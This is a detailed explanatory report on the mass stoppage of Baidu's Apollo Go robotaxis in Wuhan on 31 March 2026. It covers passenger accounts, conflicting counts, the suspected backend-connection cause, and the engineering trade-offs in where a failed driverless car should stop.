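# How Apollo Go robotaxis stopped and stranded passengers in the Wuhan outage of 31 March 2026

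## How Apollo Go's driverless taxis work and what they depend on

Apollo Go is a driverless taxi service run by the Chinese internet company Baidu. Passengers order a car with a phone app. Wuhan, a city of about 14 million people in central China, has the service's largest Chinese fleet. On the evening of 31 March 2026, many of those cars stopped on the city's roads, some with passengers inside. How serious such a stop is depends on the road the car is on and on who or what can still move it.

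### Apollo Go in Wuhan before the outage

Apollo Go launched in 2021 and started in Wuhan in May 2022 (Liu and Chen, *Wuhan police rescue passengers stranded in robotaxis*, 2026). In August 2022 the city allowed Baidu to charge for rides in cars without a safety driver, the employee who sits behind the wheel and takes over when the software fails. In December 2022 the driverless fleet had a little over 50 cars and covered about 130 square kilometres (Xinhua, *Baidu operates driverless taxi night service in Wuhan*, 2022), an area with 1 million residents (Robotics and Automation News, 2022). During 2023 the fleet grew to 300 cars and the area to 1,100 square kilometres, with 4 million residents (Jiemian, *Baidu's robotaxis get Wuhan moving*).

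Later counts seem to disagree, partly because they cover different cars. Bloomberg's *China's gig workers stress over their incomes* (2024) reports more than 500 Baidu robotaxis on the streets in the summer of 2024. At that time Baidu still ran some cars with a person in the driver's seat, and only a little over half of its rides nationwide were fully driverless. Xinhua's *China's burgeoning autonomous driving industry fuels robotaxi use, development* (2025) includes only the fully driverless cars in Wuhan and gives a figure of more than 400 for October 2024. The two figures would be consistent if about a hundred cars still had a person in the driver's seat, but that is a guess.

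The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) puts the number of driverless cars in the city at more than 1,000 but gives no source. The figure is plausible, since Baidu said in 2024 that it would add 1,000 cars by the end of that year. The company's last results before the outage do not confirm it, because Baidu (2026) reported 3.4 million driverless rides in the last quarter of 2025 and a presence in 26 cities, with no separate count for Wuhan.

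By May 2024 Baidu said its service area covered about 3,000 square kilometres of greater Wuhan. This was not the whole city, and Bloomberg found that the app had restrictions in at least two parts of town. The area included long routes, such as those to Tianhe Airport, 25 kilometres from the centre. Baidu added the airport in 2023, first for invited customers and from September for everyone, according to IoT World Today's *Baidu Launches First Driverless Airport Rides in China*. Rivers divide Wuhan into three parts, so many trips across town have to use a bridge.

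The cars were known for being slow. On Bloomberg's test ride in July 2024, the taxi mostly moved at about 20 kilometres per hour and never went above 50. By March 2026, though, the fleet was also using the city's ring roads and elevated highways, where some of the cars stopped during the outage, according to The Next Web.

A ring road takes traffic around a city centre. Where it is elevated, it runs on pillars above the streets, with a barrier along each edge. Traffic is fast and can leave only by ramps, which are often far apart. Many stretches have a narrow shoulder or none, so a car in trouble may be unable to pull over as it usually could on a city street, and a passenger who opens the door may step out beside moving traffic.

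### What the car does and what the backend does

Most of the vocabulary for driverless cars comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, by SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers. China's State Administration for Market Regulation published the country's own, broadly similar version, *Taxonomy of Driving Automation for Vehicles* (2021), numbered GB/T 40429.

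Driving consists of steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road, recognising what is on it and reacting, planning manoeuvres such as lane changes, and signalling to others. The automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software in the car that does all of this while it is switched on. Speed is a good reason to do this work in the car. At 60 kilometres per hour, a car travels almost 17 metres every second, so it cannot wait for a distant computer to respond before it brakes.

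Driving in this sense does not include choosing the destination or scheduling the trip. Those tasks belong to the backend, the operator's remote computers and staff systems, which exchange data with each car over a mobile network. According to SAE International, an operator's staff and software typically put cars into service, authorise each trip and its route, handle breakdowns and customers' requests, arrange remote help, and deal with the police on the car's behalf. Passengers depend on the backend too. It processes orders placed in the app, and riders who want help from the operator have to reach its staff by phone or through equipment in the car. They cannot take over the driving, because a transparent divider, reported by Bloomberg's journalists, separates them from the empty driver's seat.

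A robotaxi of this kind normally carries a detailed map on board and compares it with what its sensors detect, while the operator prepares the map and sends updates.

Under the 2023 guideline of China's transport ministry, an operator's cars must send key data in real time to the operator and the local authorities. The data include the car's position and speed, whether a person or the software is in control, video from around the car, any faults, and any remote commands the car has received. The car must also store data from at least the 90 seconds before any failure of the automated driving. If Apollo Go's cars met that requirement, there should be a record of the moments before each stop.

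This division of work is general and doesn't specify what an Apollo Go car does when the backend stops responding. The car could finish its trip, look for a place to pull over, or brake where it is. An engineer could defend any of these, though nobody can help the passengers if the car drives on, and it blocks other traffic if it brakes at once.

### Level 4 and the minimal risk condition

Apollo Go's cars are Level 4 vehicles, which means the automated driving system (ADS) does all the driving within set areas and conditions and does not need a human ready to take over. If something goes wrong, the ADS has to bring the car to a safe stop by itself. A Level 3 system may instead hand control to a person who is ready to drive. A Level 5 system would work wherever a car can be driven.

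A Level 4 car has to be able to reach a minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The driving that leads to it, such as braking in lane or pulling onto the shoulder, is the minimal risk manoeuvre. *Minimal risk condition* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, also describes the manoeuvre as leading to the condition.

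GB/T 40429 has a list of events after which a Level 4 system must carry out the manoeuvre, provided that no user has responded to a request to take over:

- The car is about to leave the conditions for which its makers designed the system.
- The driving system, or another system in the car, has failed.
- The people on board are not in the state that the system requires.
- A user asks for the stop.

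After that, the system may give up control only once the car has reached the minimal risk condition or a driver is driving. The list does not explicitly include loss of the backend, but a manufacturer can make a working connection a condition for automated driving. A lost connection would then be a reason to stop, much like a failed sensor.

The definition of a minimal risk condition leaves open where the car should stop. In one of SAE International's examples, a Level 4 car that has a failure in a city centre switches on its hazard lights, drives to the shoulder, parks and calls for assistance. Stopping within the car's current path can also count, depending on what has failed and the conditions at the time. A car that halts in a lane where other traffic is moving may therefore have reached a minimal risk condition under the definition, even if its passengers are still at significant risk.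 The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) published a post on the term's ambiguity.

SAE International describes a "failure mitigation strategy" for failures so severe that the ADS can no longer control the car. A separate function of the vehicle then brings it to a controlled halt in its path. From outside the car, this looks the same as an in-lane stop by a working ADS, but the difference is important to an investigator because a working ADS might have been able to leave the lane.

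Car makers reduce the chance of such a total failure by installing backups, such as a second computer or power supply that can take over for long enough to complete the manoeuvre. Baidu designed its sixth-generation taxi, the RT6, with backups for its computing unit and brakes, and planned to bring 1,000 of these cars to Wuhan.

### Remote assistance and remote driving

Sometimes the ADS cannot work out how to proceed even though nothing has broken, and it can then request remote assistance. A person at a distance advises the car or confirms a choice, while the car keeps doing the driving. In an example from SAE International, a car stops for a large object in its lane. The assistant sees through the car's cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the car that it may go ahead. In another example, the assistant draws a new path around roadworks, and the ADS follows it.

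In remote driving, a person who is not in the driver's seat steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. That person is the driver, and SAE International does not count remote driving as automation. Remote driving also places much heavier demands on the network than remote assistance does. A remote assistant can send one instruction and turn to the next car, but a remote driver needs live video and controls that respond with little delay for as long as the car is moving. Neither can help a car that has lost its connection.

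"Driverless" only means that there is no driver in the car, and Chinese rules on driverless taxis assumed that somebody would be watching from elsewhere. News reports can easily miss this distinction. The Next Web, for example, contrasts the American company Waymo, which "operates with safety drivers available remotely", with a Wuhan fleet that "runs fully driverless".

### The 2023 rule on remote safety staff

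The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) allowed taxis to run without a safety officer on board if the operator could assure safety, the city government approved, and the cars stayed within designated areas. Remote safety officers then had to monitor the taxis, with at least one officer for every three cars. A fleet of 1,000 taxis, all on the road at once, would need at least 334 officers on duty.

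The ministry also required these people to be trained in the technology and the traffic rules, to know the routes, and to be able to take control of the vehicle and handle an emergency. Taking control goes beyond remote assistance and comes close to remote driving. Operators also had to write emergency plans and hold regular drills.

The ministry offered the remote option to "fully" autonomous taxis and required an officer on board "highly" automated ones. It took these categories from GB/T 40429, in which "highly automated" is Level 4 and "fully automated" is Level 5. Taken literally, the guideline would have required an officer in every Level 4 taxi, including Apollo Go's. The American research centre that published the English translation summarised the rule more loosely, as an exception for driverless taxis. That reading fits what cities were permitting. It is also more sensible, because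 the literal reading would mean the ministry had set a staffing ratio for Level 5 cars, which nobody had built.

The guideline was a trial version, and local authorities could set stricter terms. Caixin's *In Depth* (2025) reported that Wuhan's own regulation on "intelligent connected vehicles" took effect in March 2025. China had no mandatory national safety standard for Level 4 driving systems on the night of the outage; it issued its first in July 2026, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). The 1:3 ratio is therefore the minimum the ministry expected of an operator, and does not show how many people Baidu had at their screens on 31 March.

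### One fault, many cars

A ratio of one officer to three cars makes sense if cars get into trouble one at a time. But the cars in a fleet share software, maps, a backend and often a mobile network, so a single fault can disable many of them at once, which is called a common-cause failure. A spare computer in each car protects against the failure of the first computer, but offers little protection if both run the same faulty software or if the fault is in the backend.

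A signalling fault can halt every train on a railway line, so The Next Web goes too far in saying that this risk has no analogue in conventional transport. Robotaxis, however, stop on open roads, among drivers who do not expect them to.

Waymo's robotaxis in San Francisco had a similar failure in December 2025, when a fault at an electrical substation cut power and put out traffic lights across several neighbourhoods. The cars could treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but they began sending staff requests to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that the staff could not keep up, and dozens of cars blocked the streets while they waited for a reply.

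## What police and passengers reported that night

The official record of the outage is a short notice that Wuhan police published early on 1 April. According to Liu and Chen's summary of the notice, people began calling 122, the emergency number for traffic incidents, at 8:57 pm on 31 March to report Apollo Go cars that had stopped in the middle of the road and could not move. Local authorities and Apollo Go employees went to the scene, and all the passengers got out safely. Police provisionally attributed the stoppage to a "system failure", but did not say which system had failed or how many cars had stopped.

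Almost everything else known about the night comes from passengers, videos and Apollo Go's customer service. 王 (2026), in *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑*, writes that malicious complaints and false information about Baidu spread after the outage, partly through paid posters run by agencies that manage online influencers, and that Baidu went to the police about it. This claim is hard to check because 王 does not identify any of the false posts and the column comes from a self-published account. It is still a reason to trust named passengers more than anonymous posts.

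### The order of events

The times below are a mix of official times and passengers' estimates.

- About 8:30 pm: a woman surnamed Zhou got into a robotaxi, by her account in City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*.
- About 8:45 pm: Zhou's car stopped, a little over ten minutes into the trip. The car of a man surnamed Lu probably stopped at around the same time, since City News Service reports that at about 10:40 pm he spoke of nearly two hours inside it.
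- 8:57 pm: the 122 line began to receive calls from the public. Liu and Chen give this time, and so does Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026).
- 9 pm: a passenger on an overpass started calling customer service, according to a post on the social media platform Rednote that ACS (2026), an Australian computing association, quotes.
- After 10:30 pm: the same passenger's order ended in a cancellation, with the car still on the overpass.
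- About 11 pm: traffic officers and an Apollo Go driver reached Lu and escorted him off the elevated road, according to City News Service.
- Early on 1 April: police published their notice. All the stranded passengers were out by the early hours, according to TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026), and traffic was gradually returning to normal.

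The notice gives 8:57 pm as the time when people began to phone the police, which TechNode misreads as the time when the cars began to stop. Zhou's car had already been standing for more than ten minutes by then, if her estimate is right. Such a delay would not be surprising, because a passenger in a stopped taxi would probably try the taxi company before the police. Nobody has published when the fault began or when Baidu's staff first noticed it.

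### Mr Lu on the Third Ring Road

*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) gives Lu's full name as Lu Guanggu. City News Service uses only the surname, but the details match so closely that both accounts almost certainly describe the same man. His robotaxi stopped abruptly on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road, during a trip that usually takes about 20 minutes. He said it was in the middle of the road, "with large trucks speeding past on both sides", and that he was terrified.

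City News Service reported that the in-car SOS system was useless when Lu tried to get help. He also repeatedly called the number on the rear-seat screen, and a video he provided shows the calls hanging up automatically. He eventually reached customer service on its public hotline and was told that a specialist would come. When nobody had come after nearly an hour, he called the police, who arrived with the Apollo Go driver at about 11 pm.

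Wang's version adds that the app still showed the trip as active and that, about 30 minutes after the trouble began, an automated voice message in the car attributed the problem to a "network issue". Lu could open the doors but stayed inside because of the heavy traffic. According to Lu, the car pulled off the main carriageway only after the SOS system had responded.

This is hard to reconcile with a useless SOS system and a police rescue, although both versions could be true. The SOS system may have failed for a long time before it worked. The car may then have moved to the side, and Lu may still have needed an escort down from the ring road. Or the Apollo Go driver may have moved the car, and the English article omitted this. Neither article gives a time for the move.

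It would help an investigator to know whether Lu's car drove itself off the carriageway or needed a human driver. If it drove itself, its steering, brakes and ADS were all working by then, and it had perhaps been waiting for an instruction. If it needed a human driver, the ADS may have been out of action.

Lu's times do not quite agree either. If nearly two hours had passed by 10:40 pm, well over two hours had passed by 11 pm, but Wang gives nearly two hours for the whole journey. Lu was frightened and gave round figures, and his car may have stopped closer to 9 pm. Zhou's account is therefore better evidence that the first cars stopped at about 8:45 pm.

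### Ms Zhou on an elevated road

Zhou said she got repeated prompts about a problem during the trip, along with advice not to open the door. After more than ten minutes, the car suddenly stopped on an elevated road, and she did not dare to get out.

She called both the car's emergency contact and the app's customer service, and waited a long time for an answer. Staff promised to send a specialist, but an hour and a half later nobody had come. Traffic police who were passing by eventually rescued her.

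Zhou described the prompts as coming before the stop. If that order is right, the car detected a fault but kept driving for some time and onto an elevated road, which would be odd. But people often recount such events out of order, and City News Service published her account in translation, so her one sentence is weak evidence of the sequence.

Many English-language articles include the stories of Lu and Zhou but add little independent support. For example, Gizmodo's *What Happens When Your Robotaxi Glitches?* (2026) took both from the website CarNewsChina and gives Chinese television news as their likely original source.

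### The passenger who got an answer in seconds

A third passenger, whom no outlet names, had a much easier time. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) gives the fullest account, quoting the Chinese outlet Red Star News.

The car followed the right route but drove a little jerkily from the start. It turned a corner and stopped abruptly. The screen displayed a message that the driving system had an abnormality, that staff would arrive within five minutes, and that the passenger should stay in the car with the seat belt fastened.

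The passenger waited ten minutes and then pressed the SOS button on the ceiling. A customer service agent answered after a little over ten seconds, asked about the trip and blamed a network fault. The agent said that staff were on their way but that the passenger could get out before they arrived, and offered a refund. The door button worked normally, and the passenger walked away.

The Taipei Times printed a shorter Associated Press account of this story that omitted the agent's permission to leave. Without that detail, the passenger seems to have ignored the operator's advice, although in the longer account a member of staff overrode the message on the screen.

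The passenger did not say what kind of road this was. The car had just set off and turned a corner, so it was more likely to be on an ordinary street than on a ring road, which would explain why getting out was so simple. The time is also unknown. If this was one of the first cars to stop, the call may have come in before the lines filled up, but that is a guess.

A slow or intermittent fault might explain the jerky start, whereas a clean break in the connection would not obviously make a car drive that way. But one passenger's impression is weak evidence, and a robotaxi can brake and hesitate for many ordinary reasons.

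### Shorter accounts

The Rednote passenger whom ACS quotes was stuck for more than 90 minutes on an overpass "with dump trucks all around me". The passenger got through to customer service only after repeated calls, and everyone who answered claimed to have already sent a specialist. Rescue eventually came, but the passenger complained that customer service had offered "useless platitudes" and no way of handling an emergency. This passenger could be Zhou, since their stories are similar, although Zhou mentioned a full fare and the Rednote passenger mentioned a cancelled order.

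*消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a short item on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 about the return of the service, describes a man who pressed the emergency button several times, only for the system to hang up each time. It took more than 20 calls to the hotline to get an answer, and the rescuers were still slow to arrive. The man may well be Lu. KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, describes a passenger who pressed the button and got no response.

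One passenger was out with their family when the car stopped in the middle of an elevated road, according to a report by the Chinese outlet Fengmian News that fnnews repeats in *Over 100 Baidu Robotaxis Break Down in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers on Roads* (2026). The journalist Zeyi Yang spoke to a woman who needed 30 minutes to reach a customer representative, according to a post by Yang that both ACS and Gizmodo reproduce.

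The SOS button worked within seconds for at least one passenger, but for some the call dropped and for others nothing happened, so TechNode's statement that the SOS buttons failed is too broad. Nobody has published figures on how many passengers pressed the button or how many got through.

Accounts also differ somewhat on whether passengers were trapped. Liu and Chen write that passengers could not get out, but attribute this to passing traffic. The accounts that mention the doors agree that they opened. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that a traffic police officer also said this, and that some passengers hesitated to get out because of the traffic and called the police. No passenger in these accounts reports a locked door.

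### How many cars stopped

Most articles give a figure of about 100 cars, based on little evidence. Reuters attributes "at least 100" to the same traffic officer, speaking in a video published by the Shanghai news outlet The Paper. The officer made the remark during or soon after the outage, and the police did not include the number in their notice, though an officer on duty that night could well have heard a reliable total.

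Liu and Chen, writing on the afternoon of 1 April, found rumours online but no official count of cars or passengers. Bloomberg's reporters also described the number as unclear, in an article that Insurance Journal ran as *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers* (2026). The Associated Press, however, attributes "more than 100" to the police statement. It seems to have merged the officer's remark with the notice, and readers would reasonably take the figure to be official.

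Other numbers have even less behind them:

- TechNode has "nearly dozens", from witnesses and passengers, who could only have seen the cars near them.
- ACS has "hundreds", with no source.
- A look back after 100 days, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), has 80 to 100, also with no source.
- KOCPC has about 180, and credits this to a later statement by the traffic police.

The last of these figures should count as unconfirmed. It would be the best one if the statement existed, but no other outlet mentions the statement, and FintecDaily's long account from September doesn't include the number. "At least 100, according to one officer" is about as much as the evidence supports.

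KOCPC lists stopped cars on stretches of the Second Ring Road in the Optics Valley and Hankou districts, the Yuehu bridge and tunnel, the Xiongchu Highway and the southern Third Ring Road. These places are far enough apart that a local cause, such as a single failed mobile phone mast, is unlikely. Witnesses told TechNode that cars had stopped in fast lanes and in the centre of elevated roads, with their hazard lights flashing.

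It is unclear what share of the fleet stopped. If Wuhan had 1,000 cars, as The Next Web reported, 100 would be a tenth of them. The Associated Press reported only "hundreds" of cars in Wuhan and more than 1,000 in Baidu's whole fleet, which would make the share larger. Even a firm total wouldn't show what share of the cars on the road stopped, because some would have been parked or charging at nine in the evening. A fault that stopped every car on the road would be different from one that stopped a third of them, but no source reports whether any Apollo Go taxi in Wuhan kept driving.

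The Associated Press calls this the first reported mass shutdown of robotaxis in China, though there had been smaller ones. FintecDaily mentions that several Apollo Go cars stopped on Wuhan's streets and held up traffic in July 2024, and that Baidu suspended the service that August because of a fault in its maps.

### Collisions

Police reported no injuries, and no later article contradicts them. Several outlets do report crashes, however. Wang mentions videos in which other vehicles had rear-ended some cars. Yang posted dashcam footage of one crash and wrote of crashes on highways. A BBC report, republished in Sri Lanka by The Morning as *Mass robotaxi malfunction halts traffic in Chinese city* (2026), says more cautiously that a similar video "appeared" to show that the outage had led to a collision on a highway.

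TechNode says the stalled cars led to multiple rear-end collisions but gives no source. The retrospective on 凤凰网 makes the same claim and adds that the drivers behind could not swerve in time.

The police notice and the videos are compatible, since cars can collide without hurting anyone. At least one crash very probably happened, and the reports of several are plausible given where the cars were standing. There is no official count of collisions, and it is not known whether any of the damaged robotaxis had passengers in them. Police published their notice within hours of the rescues, so it would not include injuries reported days later.

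### What each party said about the cause

"System failure", "system fault" and "system malfunction" are English translations of the same preliminary police phrase. The phrase does not specify which system failed, which could be the ADS in each car, the backend or the connection between them. Gizmodo writes that Baidu later gave the system failure explanation, but Reuters attributes it to the police, and Baidu had not responded to Reuters' request for comment.

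Apollo Go's customer service blamed the network. The agent on the SOS line gave the unnamed passenger this reason, as did the recorded message in Lu's car. Representatives also told local media about network abnormalities, according to EVMagz (2026). These statements, reported separately, are the closest thing to an explanation from the company.

The three reports are not independent evidence, though, if the agents were all reading from one script. An agent with dozens of callers waiting is also unlikely to know what has gone wrong in a data centre. Apollo Go's staff also gave inconsistent answers about simpler matters. A representative told City News Service that they knew nothing of a widespread malfunction and could only look into a case with a vehicle number. Customer service told Wang that operations in Wuhan had resumed, but 凤凰网 and FintecDaily report that it confirmed a citywide suspension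 on 1 April.

Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, told Wang that because so many cars stopped at the same time, a breakdown in communication between the cars and the backend was more likely than a failure of the automated driving software.

This is a reasonable inference, but Zhu made it from outside the company, and other explanations also fit the stops. A faulty software update could have disabled many cars at once. A "communication" failure could have started in the mobile network or in Baidu's own servers.

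Passengers on the ring roads phoned the police, the hotline and journalists while they waited, so Wuhan's public mobile networks were evidently working. That makes a fault on Baidu's side, or in a data connection that only its cars use, somewhat more likely than a general network failure. The SOS call that went through shows that at least one car could still connect a voice call to staff. Its driving data may still not have been getting through, because a car may well use a separate line for calls.

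Industry sources told The Paper that the cars had probably run into an unexpected situation and triggered a safety self-check, according to FintecDaily and EVMagz. The sources described the stop as a "proactive strategy" to ensure safety and compared it to the behaviour of Waymo's cars in San Francisco the previous December. Analysts in TechNode's article suggest a similar explanation, in which either a cloud communication problem or a weakness in the algorithms triggered the stop.

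This explanation is compatible with Zhu's view. A lost link could be the unexpected situation, and the self-check could be why the cars responded to it by stopping. The Paper's sources explained the response but did not say what triggered it. They also made the event sound more routine than it was, since it made little difference to the passengers on the Third Ring Road whether their car had stopped by design.

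Over the summer, news outlets stated these guesses as fact. The July article on 凤凰网 states that the cars lost communication with the cloud platform, which triggered their "minimal risk strategy" and made them stop where they were. It names no source for any of this. The portal's August item also cites a "cloud system fault". FintecDaily calls the event a large-scale cloud failure in the same sentence that reports Apollo Go has never disclosed the cause.

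The lost-link explanation may well be correct, since it fits the simultaneous stops and what customer service told people. But the later articles contain no new evidence for it, so they don't make it any more certain than it was when Zhu suggested it.

FintecDaily reports that on 2 April an employee of Wuhan's transport bureau told journalists that the authorities had begun a full investigation into the root cause and would publish the conclusions and the company's corrective measures. *System glitch halts Apollo Go robotaxis in Wuhan* (Cheng, 2026) reports that the next day the cause was still under investigation and Apollo Go had not issued a formal public response.

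A Chinese news outlet sent Apollo Go questions on 26 August 2026 about the repairs and the return of service, and had received no reply when it published its article. FintecDaily reported on 5 September that the company had still not disclosed the trigger, the details of its repairs or any changes to its system. In late November, 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), which reports on road tests in Wuhan ahead of a phased return, refers to the outage only as an "abnormal" stoppage of many cars. No published findings from the transport bureau are known.

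### Fares and compensation

Zhou said that Apollo Go charged her the full fare and that customer service did not mention compensation. Staff offered a refund to the passenger who reached them through the SOS button, during that call. There is no report of whether the Rednote passenger was charged after the order was cancelled.

Lu received the most compensation. Wang lists a free ride, another free trip and two vouchers worth 20 yuan each. The free ride may mean that the company waived that evening's fare, though the article does not explain it. Lu did not think the offer made up for the lost time or the distress.

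A passenger who spoke to 王 in June had been stuck for a long time in the middle of an elevated road, too scared to get out and close to tears. The passenger received only a half-price coupon as compensation. 王 says a 10-kilometre Apollo Go ride in Wuhan costs between 4 and 16 yuan, so the coupon would save between 2 and 8 yuan on a trip of that length, or about a dollar at most. At those prices, each of Lu's vouchers would cover one such ride.

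Timing may explain some of these differences. City News Service published Zhou's complaint the day after the outage, and the company could have refunded her later. But there is no sign of a public compensation scheme, and the offers passengers described follow no obvious rule, such as an amount per hour of waiting.

Apollo Go updated the risk notice in its booking app on 18 August, according to FintecDaily. The notice describes the technology as still being tested and verified, and lists network faults, loss of communication, hacking and power failures among the known risks. It treats anyone who orders a ride as having voluntarily accepted these risks.

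## Choosing where a failed car should stop

Many of the Apollo Go cars that failed on Wuhan's elevated roads stopped in lanes with moving traffic. Robotaxi companies generally design their cars to pull over when something goes wrong, and the technology news site Tech Brew reported a few days later that it was still unclear why these cars did not.

A car that detects a fault or loses contact with its backend has four main options. It can brake in its lane, move to the outer lane, pull onto the shoulder or drive on to the next exit. The further it goes, the safer its stopping place usually is, but more of its equipment has to keep working on the way.

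### What each option needs

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2024) classifies minimal risk manoeuvres in its standard 23793-1. In a Type 1 manoeuvre, or straight stop, the car brakes in a straight line. In Type 2, an in-lane stop, it also steers to stay in its lane. Type 3 is a stop on the shoulder, but ISO registered the project to set requirements for it only in August 2024, and Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, still cited a draft of them. So at the time of the outage, engineers had a published international standard for stopping in a lane but not for reaching the shoulder.

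The table below is a general estimate of what each option needs and does not describe Baidu's cars in particular.

| Option | Sensors | Map | Steering | Power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brake in lane | Wheel speed at least; forward sensors to avoid the vehicle ahead | None on a straight road | None on a straight road; lane-keeping on a bend | A few seconds |
| Move to the outer lane | Forward, side and rear sensors to find a gap | Lane layout, unless the cameras can read the markings | Full, for one or more lane changes | Up to about a minute |
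| Reach a shoulder | The same, plus detection of people and objects on the shoulder | Where a shoulder begins and how wide it is | Full, and precise at low speed | A minute or more |
| Drive to the next exit | Nearly everything that normal driving needs | Detailed map with exits and places to stop | Full | Several minutes |

None of these options needs the backend, as long as the car carries its own map.

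**Braking in the lane** suits a car that can do almost nothing else. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of research on emergency fallbacks, describes an extreme example, the "Blind Safe Stop" that Jonasson and colleagues validated in 2020. It is for a power failure so severe that the car can no longer locate itself from outside signals. It uses only wheel-speed and steering-angle sensors, from which a computer can estimate how far the car has moved and how sharply it has turned.

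The disadvantage is that the car ends up standing in traffic, and the driver behind cannot anticipate the stop. In *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025) simulated this using about 186,000 starting scenes from drone recordings of a straight city street, each with one vehicle following another. The front car lost its connection and braked to a standstill, and the driver behind reacted after a fixed delay. With a two-second delay, the simpler of their two driver models resulted in a collision in 49% of the scenes when the front car braked firmly, and in 19% when it braked half as hard. With the other model, the figures were 73% and 35%.

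These are shares of selected scenes, not real crash rates. The simulated front car was also driven remotely and had no ADS of its own. But the driver behind a robotaxi would face much the same problem, so the advantage of gentler braking should carry over. However, the gentle stop from 60 kilometres per hour takes about 80 metres, compared with about 40 for the firm one, and the car has to stay in its lane and avoid obstacles for the whole distance.

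**The outer lane** is the right-hand one in China. A car that stops there is out of the fastest traffic, and trucks pass it only on the left because the barrier is on its right. But it is still in a live lane, and near a ramp it may block vehicles joining or leaving. The car also needs a reliable view to the side and rear to get there.

An Apollo Go car might need several lane changes to pull over. In *Comparing Robotaxis*, Smith describes rides in Wuhan in early 2025 on which the cars seemed to prefer the left lane, even though they drove much slower than the surrounding traffic. On freeways with a limit of 80 kilometres per hour, they never went above 72.

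**A shoulder** is usually the least risky place to stop on a highway, according to Kröger and Brettin, but many elevated stretches have none. Kröger and Brettin wrote about privately owned cars, but they mention that a shoulder may not have enough room if many vehicles in a fleet need it at once. Ten cars on the same stretch might run out of room even if a hundred spread across a city could all find a place.

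Pulling over is also harder to program than braking. *SafePlanner* (2026) describes tests of the planning software in Apollo, Baidu's driving platform. It lists faults including a failure to pull over because of an obstacle, another failure at an intersection, and a pull-over target that kept changing. These faults show how the manoeuvre can go wrong, but they are not evidence about the Wuhan fleet, which may run very different software.

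Even a car that pulls over successfully can stop in a bad place. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of automated vehicles that stopped badly or responded poorly to people. In one incident, several robotaxis in Austin, Texas, pulled over during severe weather in 2024 and partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp.

Driving to **the next exit** gets passengers off the elevated road, to a street where they can get out and a field crew can reach them. But the car has to drive for longer, and nobody can supervise it if it has lost its backend. It might also meet roadworks that it cannot handle alone.

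A car can still drive in a limited way after some faults. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from earlier research in which a sensor fails and the car can no longer detect objects as far away. The car can then keep driving under a narrower set of conditions, which would probably include a lower speed.

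Long before anything fails, a manufacturer has to plan where the car should stop. According to *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026), which functions must survive a fault depends on whether the automated driving system should keep driving in a reduced way or only reach a stop. A backup battery that lasts 20 seconds is enough for an in-lane stop, but it would not get a car to an exit two kilometres away.

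### How a lost connection can stop a healthy car

Brettin, Salem and colleagues point out that an automated driving system is technically still able to drive if its connection fails. A car with no other fault that stops after losing contact with its backend is therefore following a rule in its software.

The steps below show how such a rule could work in general. They are not an established account of what happened in Wuhan. Engineers use similar designs in many kinds of networked machines.

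1. The backend sends each car a short message at regular intervals, for example once a second. Engineers call this signal a heartbeat.
2. Each message resets a timer in the car.
3. The messages stop. A server may have crashed, the mobile network may have failed, or a software error may have blocked the messages. From inside the car, these can all look the same.
4. The timer keeps running. Designers usually allow for short gaps, since cars pass through tunnels and areas with poor reception.
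5. The timer reaches its limit, and the software marks the connection as lost.
6. In this design, a working connection is a condition for automated driving, so the car no longer meets the rules for operation.
7. The ADS begins a minimal risk manoeuvre. The car stops and switches on its hazard lights.
8. The car waits for a person to approve its return to driving.

Restarting stopped cars can prolong a short interruption. According to Kröger and Brettin, ISO's standard always requires human interaction before a car resumes driving after a minimal risk condition. If the person responsible works remotely, their approval has to travel over the same link that failed. Once the link returns, staff may still have to check the cars one at a time.

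ISO left the decision to start a manoeuvre out of its standard because the possible triggers are numerous and the industry has not agreed on how to classify them. Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30, including a long interruption of the radio link and a short interruption that exceeds what the design permits.

The time limit has to be long enough that cars don't stop at every patch of bad reception, but short enough that they don't drive unsupervised for minutes.

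A car could also respond in stages. Brettin, Salem and colleagues cite a 2020 proposal by the researcher Tao Zhang in which the vehicle might stop, pull over or drive itself to a safer state, depending on how long the connection has been gone. On a ring road, for example, a car could first slow a little and move to the right, then leave at the next exit if the connection had not come back.

A designer has decent reasons to want a disconnected car off the road fairly soon, though they do not require the car to stop in the fast lane. The transport ministry's 2023 guideline expects remote safety officers to monitor driverless taxis, which they cannot do without a link. Apollo Go also seems to rely on remote staff for difficult situations. Smith writes that when its ADS needs help, a remote driver in Baidu's Wuhan support centre steers, brakes and accelerates the car. Without that driver, the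 car might get stuck at the next set of roadworks.

Choosing where to stop is harder when the link fails while a remote driver is steering the car. Brettin, Salem and colleagues focus mainly on this problem, using the example of a car that needs a remote driver to get through roadworks. If the connection drops halfway, the ADS is left in a place that its makers did not design it for, and the car might brake as hard as it can or hit something.

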